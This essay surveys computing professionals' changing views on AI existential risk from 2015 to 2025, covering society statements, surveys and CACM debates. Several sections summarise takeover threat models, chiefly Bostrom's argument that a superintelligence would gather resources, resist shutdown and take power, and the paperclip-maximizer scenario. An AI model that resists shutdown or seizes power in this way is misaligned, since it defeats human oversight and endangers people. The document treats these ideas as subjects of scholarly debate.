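# How computing professionals' views on AI risk changed between 2015 and 2025

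## Who speaks for the computing profession, and what would count as a change of view?

Computing professionals are the people who research, teach, build and run computer systems. Over the past decade they have argued in public about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could do far more harm than ordinary software failures, including ending humanity. In 2015 the best-known computer scientists who spoke on the question mostly thought that outcome was remote. By 2025 professional societies had issued statements on large-scale AI risk, prominent researchers had signed warnings, and thousands had answered surveys about it. This is often summarized as a shift from dismissal to engagement. Whether that is right depends a good deal on who counts as part of the profession and what counts as a change of view.

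An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It need not be existential. For example, a bank that cannot shut off a trading program for an hour has lost control of it without endangering humanity. *Near-term harms* are damage from AI systems already in use, such as errors, bias, fraud, misinformation and lost jobs. Many people worry about all three, but these concerns compete for the same research money and legislators' time, so much of the disagreement is about which should come first.

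### Four societies, and the people outside them

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the largest society devoted to computing, and it describes its members as educators, researchers and professionals. *New role* (Crick, 2026), which announces Crick's election as ACM's Secretary/Treasurer, puts the membership at 103,009, more than half of it outside the United States. Every member receives the magazine Communications of the ACM, which published much of the early debate on AI risk in its editorials and signed opinion pieces.

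IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is about five times larger, with over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries. Many of them have little to do with AI, since IEEE also covers power engineering, photonics and biomedical devices. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), founded in 1979, is narrower, a scientific society for people who study AI. Its 2026 conference had 10,000 attendees, according to an interview with its executive director, Meredith Ellison, in Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026).

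The equivalent body in Britain is BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, which holds a Royal Charter to promote computing for the benefit of the public. BCS's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to August 2025 list 69,691 members, including 13,447 students, while "well over a million" people in the country work directly in IT.

Most people who write software or keep it running belong to none of these bodies. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025), a market-research estimate, gives 48.4 million developers worldwide. Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* reports the same firm's estimate of 36.5 million professionals at the start of 2025. These counts are uncertain, and JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* gives only 20.8 million professionals for the same year. Even by the lower estimate, ACM's entire membership would equal about 0.5%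 of the number of professional developers, and many ACM members are professors or students who do not develop software for a living.

AI researchers are a small part of the computing profession, but the best-known surveys on AI risk have gone to them. A hospital network administrator and a programmer who maintains a payroll system are also computing professionals, but they may know little more about how a large AI model works internally than a well-read lawyer does.

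### How much weight each kind of evidence bears

Few people write a society statement, although it can seem the weightiest evidence because it carries the name of a body with a hundred thousand members. ACM addresses the US government through its US Technology Policy Committee, which has more than 170 members by ACM's count. A sister committee deals with Europe, and ACM's Technology Policy Council oversees both. Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee drafts the text, the wider committee comments, and the committee's executive and ACM management give final approval. The core of that executive is five people: the chair, the vice chair, the previous chair and two members-at-large. Ordinary ACM members may join a subcommittee if the chair agrees, but they have no vote.

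The committee used to acknowledge this openly. In 2018, under an earlier name, it stated in a notice attached to a press release that its statements represented its own views and not necessarily the association's (Global Security Mag, 2018). Crick, after nearly a decade in ACM's governance, also mentions a gap between what its Council decides and what the wider membership experiences.

Such a statement is therefore good evidence that a small group of informed volunteers agreed on a text and that the society's management was willing to endorse it. That is important evidence of whether a subject has become respectable, but poor evidence of what members think. Membership votes would be better, but turnout can be tiny, at least on routine business. In BCS's *2026 AGM results* (2026), the resolution to appoint auditors drew 3,083 votes, under 5% of the previous August's membership.

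ACM's Technology Policy Council publishes short bulletins called TechBriefs, whose main goal, according to ACM, is "to inform rather than advocate for specific policies". A TechBrief on an AI danger shows that the council wanted policymakers to understand that danger. It may not show how the writers would rank that danger against others, and it leaves out the views of specialists who would have framed the subject differently.

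A signed viewpoint represents only its authors. It is the best available evidence of their views, since it gives their reasons in their own words. An opinion piece by a society's president is not a statement of the society's position. Likewise, a 2023 letter from researchers who had held leadership posts at AAAI does not state AAAI's position, although AAAI hosted it.

The number of signatures on an open letter doesn't show what share of the profession agrees with it, because nobody knows how many people read the letter and declined to sign, or never saw it. Signers need not work in the field. Some may also like one sentence and merely tolerate the rest, and the count doesn't separate them from people who agree with the whole letter.

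Only a survey counts disagreement as well as agreement, but surveys also leave people out. AAAI (2025) published a survey of the AI community alongside its panel's report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked in corporate research. Ellison told Association Adviser that the aim was to hear from more than "the smaller cadre of experts". The survey did that, but it didn't cover programmers outside the AI community, such as those who work on payroll systems. It also missed AI researchers who saw the invitation and chose not to answer, and they may differ from those who answered.

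A survey of a known population with a decent response rate should count as the best evidence of what people believe, and a signed article as the best evidence of why they believe it. Statements from professional societies are most useful for showing what the profession treats as part of its job.

### Probability, priority and engagement

A person's view of a risk has at least three parts. *Probability* is how likely the person thinks the harm is. *Priority* is how high they rank the risk against other problems. *Engagement* is whether they treat it as a proper subject for professional work.

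Suppose that in 2015 a security researcher put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1%, ranked it well below data breaches, and thought a conference session on it would embarrass the organisers. In 2025 the same researcher still says 1% and still worries more about breaches, but now reviews papers on how to keep AI systems under human control and thinks the work deserves funding. The researcher has reversed their view on whether the subject merits serious work, without changing their estimate of the risk or its priority. A count of conference papers would show a large change in the field, while a poll that asked only for the percentage would show none.

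A profession's overall view can also change because new people join, even if no existing member changes their mind. SlashData's *The Global Developer Population 2017* (2017) put the number of professional developers at 11 million in mid-2017. If that figure is comparable with the firm's 36.5 million for early 2025 (its methods may have changed), at least two thirds of the professional developers of 2025 were not working as such in mid-2017. These figures don't measure the growth of AI research, but there too, newcomers could account for some of the difference between surveys taken years apart, unless the same people answer both.

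### Where opinion stood in January 2015

AI researchers had looked into loss of control well before it became a news story. In 2008 AAAI's president commissioned a panel of 25 researchers on the long-term future of the field, co-chaired by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel, among other things, to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". Those concerns drew on the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines become able to design machines cleverer than themselves, each generation builds a better one, and human intelligence soon falls far behind. After months of email and telephone calls, the panel met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975.

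Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" among the panelists about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions proposed telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But the panelists also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems to limit surprises. Some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly and find out how likely it was.

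The other two subgroups dealt with nearer-term issues. They discussed privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, legal liability when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and systems that display feelings they do not have. They also discussed criminals and hostile governments using AI to attack people, which the chairs did not believe had happened yet.

This view combines low probability, low priority and cautious engagement, which contradicts the simplest account, that computer scientists dismissed the subject until events forced them to consider it. It is harder to judge how well the view represented even the panel's own members, because the text is an interim summary by the two chairs, AAAI's page on the panel lists no final report, and the word "overall" may hide considerable dissent. Expectations for AI were also modest when the panel met. The chairs noted that AI scientists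 openly called the field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post introducing their longer viewpoint, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) described AI that people already used every day to plan routes, understand speech on their phones, pick out faces in photographs and order search results. Several companies were working on self-driving cars. Still, each of these systems did one kind of job. None could hold a conversation on any topic or write a substantial program from a plain description, so anyone who feared a machine with general competence was extrapolating a long way.

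The loudest warnings came from people outside AI research. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He argued, roughly, that high intelligence can serve almost any final goal, and that gathering resources and resisting shutdown help with most goals. He concluded that a superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal would have both a reason and the ability to take power from people, and that its makers might not get a second try. That October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

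The two sides met in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with existential risk. The institute then released an open letter. Musk attended the conference, and on 15 January, as Stop Killer Robots reported, he announced a gift of $10 million for research grants in line with the letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice of 11 January from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, mentions over 70 signers. AAAI's quarterly, AI Magazine, reprinted the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with nearly 7,000 signers, and the Future of Life Institute later counted over 8,000. By then they included filmmakers, physicists and students as well as computer scientists.

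The signers made a mild request. They recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" as well as capable, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The research was to draw on economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as its designers specified). An attached document gave examples. The closest the letter comes to raising an alarm is a clause about "avoiding potential pitfalls". It contains no call for a pause or for regulation, and no mention of extinction or superintelligence.

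Several leaders of the societies signed. Tom Dietterich was AAAI's president at the time, and Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell were former presidents. Francesca Rossi co-chaired AAAI's committee on the impact and ethics of AI and was president of IJCAI, which runs a major international AI conference. Moshe Vardi was editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM. The printed list of early signers includes no president of ACM, IEEE or BCS, so the official interest in 2015 came mostly from AAAI. Even AAAI's interest was informal, since AI Magazine published the text among its letters to the editor.

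The signers of the 2015 letter held such different views that their signatures are hard to use as evidence of what they believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that a superintelligence might kill everyone, signed the same text as Oren Etzioni, a member of the sceptical panel of 2009. At least eight of that panel's 25 members, including both chairs, were among the early signers. These eight could have signed without changing their minds, because their panel had already favoured research on the behaviour of complex systems, and the signers of 2015 wanted more of it. To find out how likely any of them thought a disaster was, one has to read what they published under their own names.

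## What did leading computer scientists say about AI risk from 2015 to 2017?

Between October 2015 and October 2017, Communications of the ACM published four opinion pieces that made most of the sceptical case about AI risk. None of the writers expected superintelligent machines to threaten humanity soon, but their reasons differed, and the differences matter for judging whether opinion later changed. A sceptic may think that such machines are impossible, that they are possible but far off, or that other problems deserve attention first. New technology can refute the first two views, but it is less direct evidence against the third.

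### The argument from computational complexity

Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Horvitz, a former president, wrote the earliest piece, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015). They noted that researchers had made "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. They also doubted that an intelligence explosion could happen, because the idea conflicted with what computer scientists knew about computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

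They gave this argument one sentence, but Dietterich (2015) explained it more fully in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the website Edge. Many problems that require reasoning, such as proving theorems or finding the best strategy in a game, are *NP-hard*. This roughly means that every known method of solving them exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

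If a machine must answer yes or no to each of *n* questions, and can find the best combination of answers only by trying them all, it must try 2ⁿ combinations, or about a thousand for 10 questions, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. A computer that runs a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about ten more questions in the same time. Even if each generation of AI designed a successor a thousand times faster than itself, the successor would solve only slightly larger problems of this kind, which would not amount to an intelligence explosion.

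Some problems have a structure that lets a program skip most of the search. For example, a city has far too many possible routes for a navigation program to compare them all. But the quickest route through any junction must reach that junction by the quickest way, so the program can discard every slower way of getting there. An intelligence explosion would need machines that kept finding new shortcuts like this.

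Dietterich thought an intelligence explosion would require machines to do four things: run experiments on the world, discover new shortcuts, design new hardware and algorithms that exploit them, and give those new devices the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He did not assume that the shortcuts would run out, since few engineers would say that their own research had reached its limits. "We cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion", he concluded. He wanted people to prevent one by limiting the resources that an automated designer can give to the devices it designs. He thought this would be easy in practice because engineers do it whenever they test something new.

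So even Dietterich did not argue that computational complexity makes superintelligence impossible. The complexity argument gives a reason to expect self-improvement to slow down, but no way to estimate how capable a machine would be by then. People can't solve large NP-hard problems exactly either, but they design computer chips and plan military campaigns by finding answers that are good enough. A machine that found much better answers than the best human experts would not contradict any theorem.

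Nobody has since found a fast general method for NP-hard problems, so the mathematical part of the argument stands. But one of Dietterich's supporting observations is now out of date. He wrote that most recent advances came from machine learning that reproduced human knowledge and did not extend it. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of annual statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, describes AI models "achieving breakthrough results in science and complex reasoning".

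Michael Littman of Brown University argued from similar premises but was much more dismissive of AI risk. *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) summarizes an article in which he also appealed to NP-complete problems (the hardest members of a large class of puzzles whose answers are easy to check). Littman called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction". Complexity theory can't justify a word as strong as "purely", for the reasons Dietterich gave.

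### Five nearer risks, and a call to study loss of control

Most of the October 2015 viewpoint is about dangers closer at hand, which Dietterich and Horvitz sorted into five classes:

- **Bugs.** AI software has errors like any other software, but a system that learns from data is harder to check, and it will meet situations that its designers never imagined. The authors suggested adding a layer that watches the system, compares its behaviour with what the designers intended, and steps in or raises an alert.
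- **Cyberattacks.** Besides breaking in, an attacker can tamper with the data from which a system learns, or with the preferences that it uses to weigh one outcome against another.
- **The "Sorcerer's Apprentice".** A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour.
- **Shared autonomy.** A pilot who has not been watching closely may misread the situation on taking over from an autopilot. Airliners have had accidents this way.
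- **Effects on the economy.** Automation may explain part of the growing gap between output per person and the median wage.

The airport example is the closest they came to Bostrom's argument. They regarded many stories of out-of-control superintelligence as variations on it, in which people fail to instruct a machine correctly. Their remedy was a machine that works out what people mean, checks whether most people would find a request reasonable, and asks when in doubt. This would help with a car that follows orders too literally, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, who worried about what a system is trying to achieve. A superintelligent system might understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it.

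The authors also warned that even a fairly stupid autonomous system could do great damage if nobody supervised it and it had no failsafe. Such a system might have access to weapons, a large part of the financial markets, or equipment that synthesizes biologically active molecules.

They wrote that computer scientists "must continue to investigate" the possibility of losing control of AI "via any pathway", even if they judged the risk to be "very small and far in the future". They asked for deeper study of how superintelligence or anything else might lead to "even temporary losses of control", and for new safety practices if that study found a significant risk. They ranked the near-term risks higher. The 2009 panel had taken much the same position.

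### How the coverage made them sound more dismissive

The general public mostly met a blunter version, which began with remarks Horvitz made months before the viewpoint appeared. In January 2015, the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* reported on a video he had recorded on receiving an AAAI prize. Horvitz did say of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen". But his reason was that people would be "very proactive" in how they put AI systems to use, so his optimism depended on their effort. City A.M.'s *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence* attributed its headline's claim to Horvitz, though that claim goes well beyond what he said.

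The two authors are partly to blame. Their blog essay from the same month said AI doomsday scenarios were "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". A post on the forum LessWrong ended its quotation at that sentence. A reader complained that this cut off the rest of the paragraph, where the authors next said how much work remained to be done. The post's writer offered to change the headline, and the post is now titled *(misleading title removed)*. The sentence about science fiction does not appear in the October viewpoint.

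Even ACM's own promotion stated the October article's position more strongly than the article did. In the accompanying video, Communications of the ACM's *Rise of Concerns About AI*, the narrator says that Dietterich and Horvitz "dismiss" the fear of a *singularity*, a sudden explosion in machine intelligence. Dietterich himself says more mildly in the video that there is no reason to expect a threshold beyond which intelligence runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. The Irish Times' *Where artificial intelligence currently stands* praised the pair for addressing risks "in realistic terms", and gave programming errors and cyberattacks as examples. Linn (2015) gave a fuller account for Horvitz's employer in *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, which quoted the call to investigate loss of control near the top.

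These reports were right that Dietterich and Horvitz thought the risk was low, but most left out the request for research. Without it, their position is hard to tell from Littman's.

### Etzioni's poll, and whether distant means safe

In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam tried to look beyond a few individuals' views by listing sceptical AI researchers in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He began with Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who argued that the popular dystopian vision wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy". On this view, a program can be extremely capable without having a will of its own. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* soon responded by listing eminent researchers who took the danger seriously. Neither list can show what most researchers thought, because each compiler chose whom to include.

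In March 2016, Etzioni polled a larger group, the fellows of AAAI, whom the society honours for sustained contributions to AI. AAAI sent 193 of them an anonymous one-question poll on his behalf, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Using Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, Etzioni asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

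| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In an article for MIT Technology Review that September, Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that over 92% of respondents placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The magazine originally ran the article under a headline claiming that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. BioEdge reprinted some of the comments fellows had sent in, including "Centuries most likely. But not never."

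Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected mainly that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but reported the answers as if he had asked whether it would be dangerous. Russell was worried even though he was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom was also worried, and he thought experts tended to put too little probability on late dates.

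Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about harm in a survey. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also argued that a risk shouldn't be ignored because it is distant, just as climate change isn't ignored because its worst effects are decades away. They warned that confident denials are not a safe guide to timing either. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

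They were right about the poll. Its "more than 25 years" category grouped a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 with one who expected it in 2500, though the two might reasonably want very different things from research funders. If making such a system safe took twenty years, the first fellow would have wanted the work to begin almost at once.

The poll does show that only a quarter of the respondents, all senior AI scientists, thought superintelligence would "never" be achieved. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the result could equally have been reported as 75% thinking it inevitable. The 113 fellows who did not reply may have thought differently, and the fellows probably lean towards older researchers because the fellowship honours long careers. A much larger survey that AI Impacts ran the same year asked researchers directly about harm.

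Etzioni's response in November 2016 was conciliatory. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said of their remaining differences that "time will tell". He later published a list of warning signs that general AI was near. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, these included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that pass limited versions of the Turing test. The list implies that he thought general AI was possible but far away, and that he was prepared to change his mind.

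### Stanford's verdict in 2016

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford project that Horvitz set up to reassess the field every few years. Its first report, by 17 experts, most of them AI researchers, came out on 1 September 2016. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It expected more familiar problems, such as predictive policing that targets innocent people and AI replacing some tasks in many jobs.

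The word "imminent" limits this verdict considerably. As AI100 explains in the overview, the panel was asked to describe a typical North American city over the next fifteen years, so the finding covers the period to about 2030. In a news article that gotcha! reposted, Russell said he agreed with the sentence about imminent threats but wondered whether the report was too rosy. The physicist Max Tegmark, who led the Future of Life Institute, objected to the panel's suggestion that superhuman robots are probably impossible, pointing out that this was controversial among AI researchers. His objection was reasonable, because a study of city life to about 2030 can't support a claim about what is possible at all.

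The sceptical documents of these years also came from overlapping groups. Horvitz co-chaired the 2009 panel, co-wrote the 2015 viewpoint and founded AI100. Etzioni sat on both panels and ran the poll. The documents' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from groups with no members in common.

The project's tone had changed by November 2026, when Stanford HAI announced the third AI100 report with the summary that AI had "outrun both expectations and governance". This suggests that fifteen years was too long for anyone to forecast the technology with much confidence, though it doesn't show that the 2016 panel was wrong about an imminent threat to humankind.

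### Bundy and the argument from narrowness

*Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017) made the most complete case against worrying. Alan Bundy, a veteran AI researcher in Edinburgh, disputed the idea that computers will overtake human intelligence on a predictable date because chips keep getting faster. He argued that progress in AI needs new algorithms and new concepts as well as speed and memory. More importantly, he objected that the prediction treats intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, on which AI is climbing past one animal species after another. Bundy preferred the philosopher Aaron Sloman's picture, in which there are many kinds of intelligence and AI advances in many directions at once.

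He then turned to the most famous AI systems of recent decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could only play chess, and could not move the pieces itself. Tartan Racing, a self-driving car, won a US government competition in 2007 but could not play chess. Watson won the quiz show "Jeopardy!" in 2011 but could neither play chess nor drive a car. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go but needed a person to move the stones.

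Bundy considered joining such systems with a "Big Switch" that sends each task to the right specialist program. He noted that researchers generally thought this inadequate, because people combine different kinds of thinking on a single task. He thought scientists would surely be able to imitate human thought once they understood it, and he did not claim that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defined as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human being can, was impossible in principle. "But I am not holding my breath", he wrote, having lived through too many cycles of hype to expect this one to deliver what earlier ones had not.

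Bundy worried that people overrate narrow machines. Someone who sees a program win at Go may assume it is clever in other ways, and so trust a medical program with a disease outside its range. He wanted systems that recognize their limits and warn their users, designers with a duty to build in such warnings, and better verification methods. He thought the threats listed by Dietterich and Horvitz all came from AI that is "too dumb, not too smart". That is true of bugs and of cars that take instructions too literally, but not of their fifth class, because automation threatens wages when machines do the work well.

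Bundy acknowledged one way that dumb machines could endanger everybody. In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed a shield in space that would detect Soviet missiles and destroy them with lasers within seconds, too fast for a person to approve the decision. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that a false alarm would probably start the war that the shield was meant to prevent. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, and each time a person had stopped the response. A war started by a false alarm would be an existential loss of control without superintelligence. This example weakens Bundy's conclusion that smart machines are a distraction, because he wanted to keep a person in a position to stop the machine, and so do people who fear superintelligence.

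The premise that each AI system does one thing no longer holds, because the same model can now write a program, translate a contract and describe a photograph. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), which reproduces part of Stanford's summary, states that several leading models of 2025 meet or exceed human baselines on PhD-level questions. Developers did not build these models as sets of specialist programs with a switch to choose between them, so they are not the "Big Switch" that Bundy rejected. He expected the areas of success to get "gradually wider" and a "zoo of highly diverse AI machines" to emerge instead of general-purpose ones, but neither forecast has held up well.

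Bundy's argument from past hype also failed. Earlier disappointments were a fair reason to doubt any particular promise in 2017, but they could show only that success was unlikely soon. Nobody could use them to recognize which wave of AI research would succeed. In June 2017, four months after Bundy's article, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

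Bundy's point about many kinds of intelligence holds up better, but it proves less than he wanted. It refutes predictions that derive a date for superintelligence from the speed of computer chips. It doesn't rule out a machine that surpasses people on most kinds of intelligence at once, or on the few that matter most for gaining power, such as planning and persuasion. The warning about misplaced trust doesn't depend on machines being narrow, since a chatbot that talks sensibly about everything probably invites more misplaced trust than Deep Blue did.

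### "Mere logical possibility"

In the same issue, *AI Dangers* (Dubhashi and Lappin, 2017) also attacked the evidence for superintelligence. Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology, and Shalom Lappin, a linguist at the University of Gothenburg, accepted that *deep learning* had brought dramatic progress in recognizing speech and images. Deep learning trains networks of simple artificial neurons, arranged in many layers, on large amounts of data. But they wrote that nearly all the recent successes came from *supervised* learning, in which people label the examples ("cat", "dog") before the machine learns from them, and most of the world's data has no labels. The successes were also in specialized tasks that need no complex reasoning, and the algorithms did not improve themselves in the way that Good's intelligence explosion requires.

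Dubhashi and Lappin treated Bostrom's reasoning as subtler than the argument from faster chips, and described his best-known thought experiment, in which someone builds a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. As the machine grows more capable, it adopts further goals that help with the first, and one of these might be to turn every available resource, including people, into paper clips. They granted that this was possible in principle. They thought reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, came closest to it, and they called the state of that technology "thoroughly primitive".

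Their main objection was that the argument for existential risk rests on "mere logical possibility". Many disasters are logically possible, they argued, and before responding to one, people need a decent estimate of its likelihood and an understanding of what would cause it. They said scientists had both for climate change and gene editing but neither for superintelligence.

This argument is better than Bundy's because it would have applied even if AI had been less narrow. However, Dubhashi and Lappin judged the probability of a singularity to be "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", while also writing that AI was too immature for credible risk assessment. If that was true, nobody could have known that the probability was exceedingly small. They attributed the same judgement to most leading researchers but cited no survey, and Etzioni's poll could not have served as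 a survey of views on the risk.

Their technical premises have fared about as badly as Bundy's. Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which needs no human labels, so the shortage of labelled data was not the barrier it seemed. They also quoted three leaders of deep learning, who expected major progress from systems that combine learned representations with complex reasoning. Stanford HAI now reports breakthroughs in areas including complex reasoning, so by their own test the time for major progress has arrived.

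They wanted researchers to take safety seriously, and praised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, for tying its concerns to real machine-learning research. But they gave priority to job losses. They cited estimates that automation could eliminate up to half of all jobs in countries like the United States and Sweden within a few decades, and they saw no government with a plausible plan for dealing with this. Bundy also discussed employment, citing Moshe Vardi, the magazine's editor-in-chief, who had written about it in 2015.

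### The readers reply

Readers quickly noticed the weak points, and Myriam Abramson, of Arlington, Virginia, argued with Bundy over the four systems in the letters pages. She thought that they gave a poor picture of the field, which already included surveillance software, Siri and programs that recognized images about as well as people. She added that DeepMind had combined deep learning with reinforcement learning in a program that could see the game as well as play it, and that new techniques would reduce the need for labelled data. She wrote that anyone who inferred from four deliberately narrow programs that smart machines are no threat was arguing from a "false premise".

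Bundy answered that the systems were narrow because nobody knew how to build a general one, and that AGI "still looks distant". He thought Abramson had made exactly the mistake Bundy was warning about, by extrapolating from a spectacular success in one area to success elsewhere. He repeated that the danger was to humans "but not to humanity".

Abramson better anticipated where the technology was going, since the need for labels fell and the programs became more general. She wrote less in her letter about the danger itself. She said that smart machines threaten humanity "in indirect ways", but did not explain what those ways were.

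Martin Smith, of McLean, Virginia, replied to both February viewpoints in *Address the Consequences of AI in Advance*. He conceded most of their technical points and agreed that faster hardware doesn't produce general intelligence by itself. But he wrote that computer science might be "just one conceptual breakthrough away" from it, and that the consequences would then arrive fast because the necessary computers, sensors and algorithms already existed. He didn't know whether the breakthrough would take a day or ten years, and he thought no one else did either. He argued that "study of the consequences is not premature."

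This letter identifies the main weakness in the sceptics' case. Bundy, Dubhashi and Lappin all accepted that general or superintelligent AI was possible in principle, so their confidence depended on when it would arrive, and they had little evidence about that beyond the limits of the programs then in use. If scientific breakthroughs come in "unanticipated spurts", as Dubhashi and Lappin themselves wrote, those limits are a poor guide to the next ten years. Smith's conclusion matches what Dietterich and Horvitz had asked for in 2015.

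### Parnas and untrustworthy programs

In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, objected to *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually work but have no theory behind them. He argued that people can use such rules safely because they tend to notice when a rule recommends something stupid, while a computer carries it out anyway. He also complained that in more than fifty years he had never heard a scientific definition of AI. The paper hardly discussed superintelligence.

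Parnas thought a program could safely use a heuristic to choose among answers that are all acceptable, or to speed up a search that would settle the question even without it. He called any other use of heuristics "untrustworthy programming".

He supported this with stories from his early career. He examined a 1967 thesis on a program that supposedly understood drawings and questions about them. He asked to try the program and repeatedly made it fail. The student's supervisor, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users". Another student had written an AI program that generated parsers, the software that breaks a computer program into its grammatical parts. Allen Newell, also a founder of AI, thought the thesis was good, but Robert Floyd, an expert on parsing, disagreed because nobody could say which grammars the program could handle, and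 older mathematical methods provably handled more.

In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a reader named Kartoun understood Parnas to fear that AI would make people superfluous. Kartoun proposed an equation for the risk, modelled on the one astronomers use to estimate the number of alien civilizations. Parnas replied that he had only reported that fear and did not share it, and that no formula could predict the risk of something that nobody had defined.

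Several of his technical judgements soon looked wrong. He wrote that artificial neural networks "can perform simple tasks" and saw no reason to think they were a practical way to solve problems, but they now underlie all the leading AI models. He also cited CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, as a sign that machines could not read well, but software has long been able to read them.

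But his argument did not depend on AI being weak. He held that people cannot trust a device unless they know how it works, and engineers still can't list in advance the conditions under which a large neural network will fail. By his standard, such networks should not be used for any job in which a wrong answer matters. He also warned that programs which "almost always work" are dangerous because people learn to depend on them, and this danger grows as the programs improve.

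## How did the positions of ACM, IEEE, AAAI and BCS change?

Bundy, Parnas and the other sceptics of 2015–2017 signed their articles as individuals. In the same years, committees of ACM and IEEE were writing their own documents about AI. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, BCS and a group of AAAI presidents each published an open letter. The earliest of these documents has a section on superintelligence, and the bluntest denial that AI threatens humanity dates from 2023, so there was no steady shift from dismissing AI risk to engaging with it.

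### IEEE takes up superintelligence, then leaves it out

IEEE released a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public comment on 13 December 2016. More than a hundred specialists in AI, law, ethics and policy worked on it, with a separate committee writing each of its eight sections. One committee covered artificial superintelligence and AGI, which it described loosely as "future highly capable AI systems".

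This committee thought that such systems might bring great prosperity and change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. But it warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as a system gains autonomy and works in more domains, and that making a more general system safe afterwards may be difficult. The committee's summary doesn't mention extinction, but the dangers it describes are close to loss of control.

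Two months before Bundy told ACM's readers that smart machines were no threat to humanity, a document published under IEEE's name treated the safety of such machines as work for engineers. The document is weaker evidence of what most engineers thought. The committee's chairs were Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. People at both organisations already regarded AI as an existential risk, and IEEE's project let them write a section about it.

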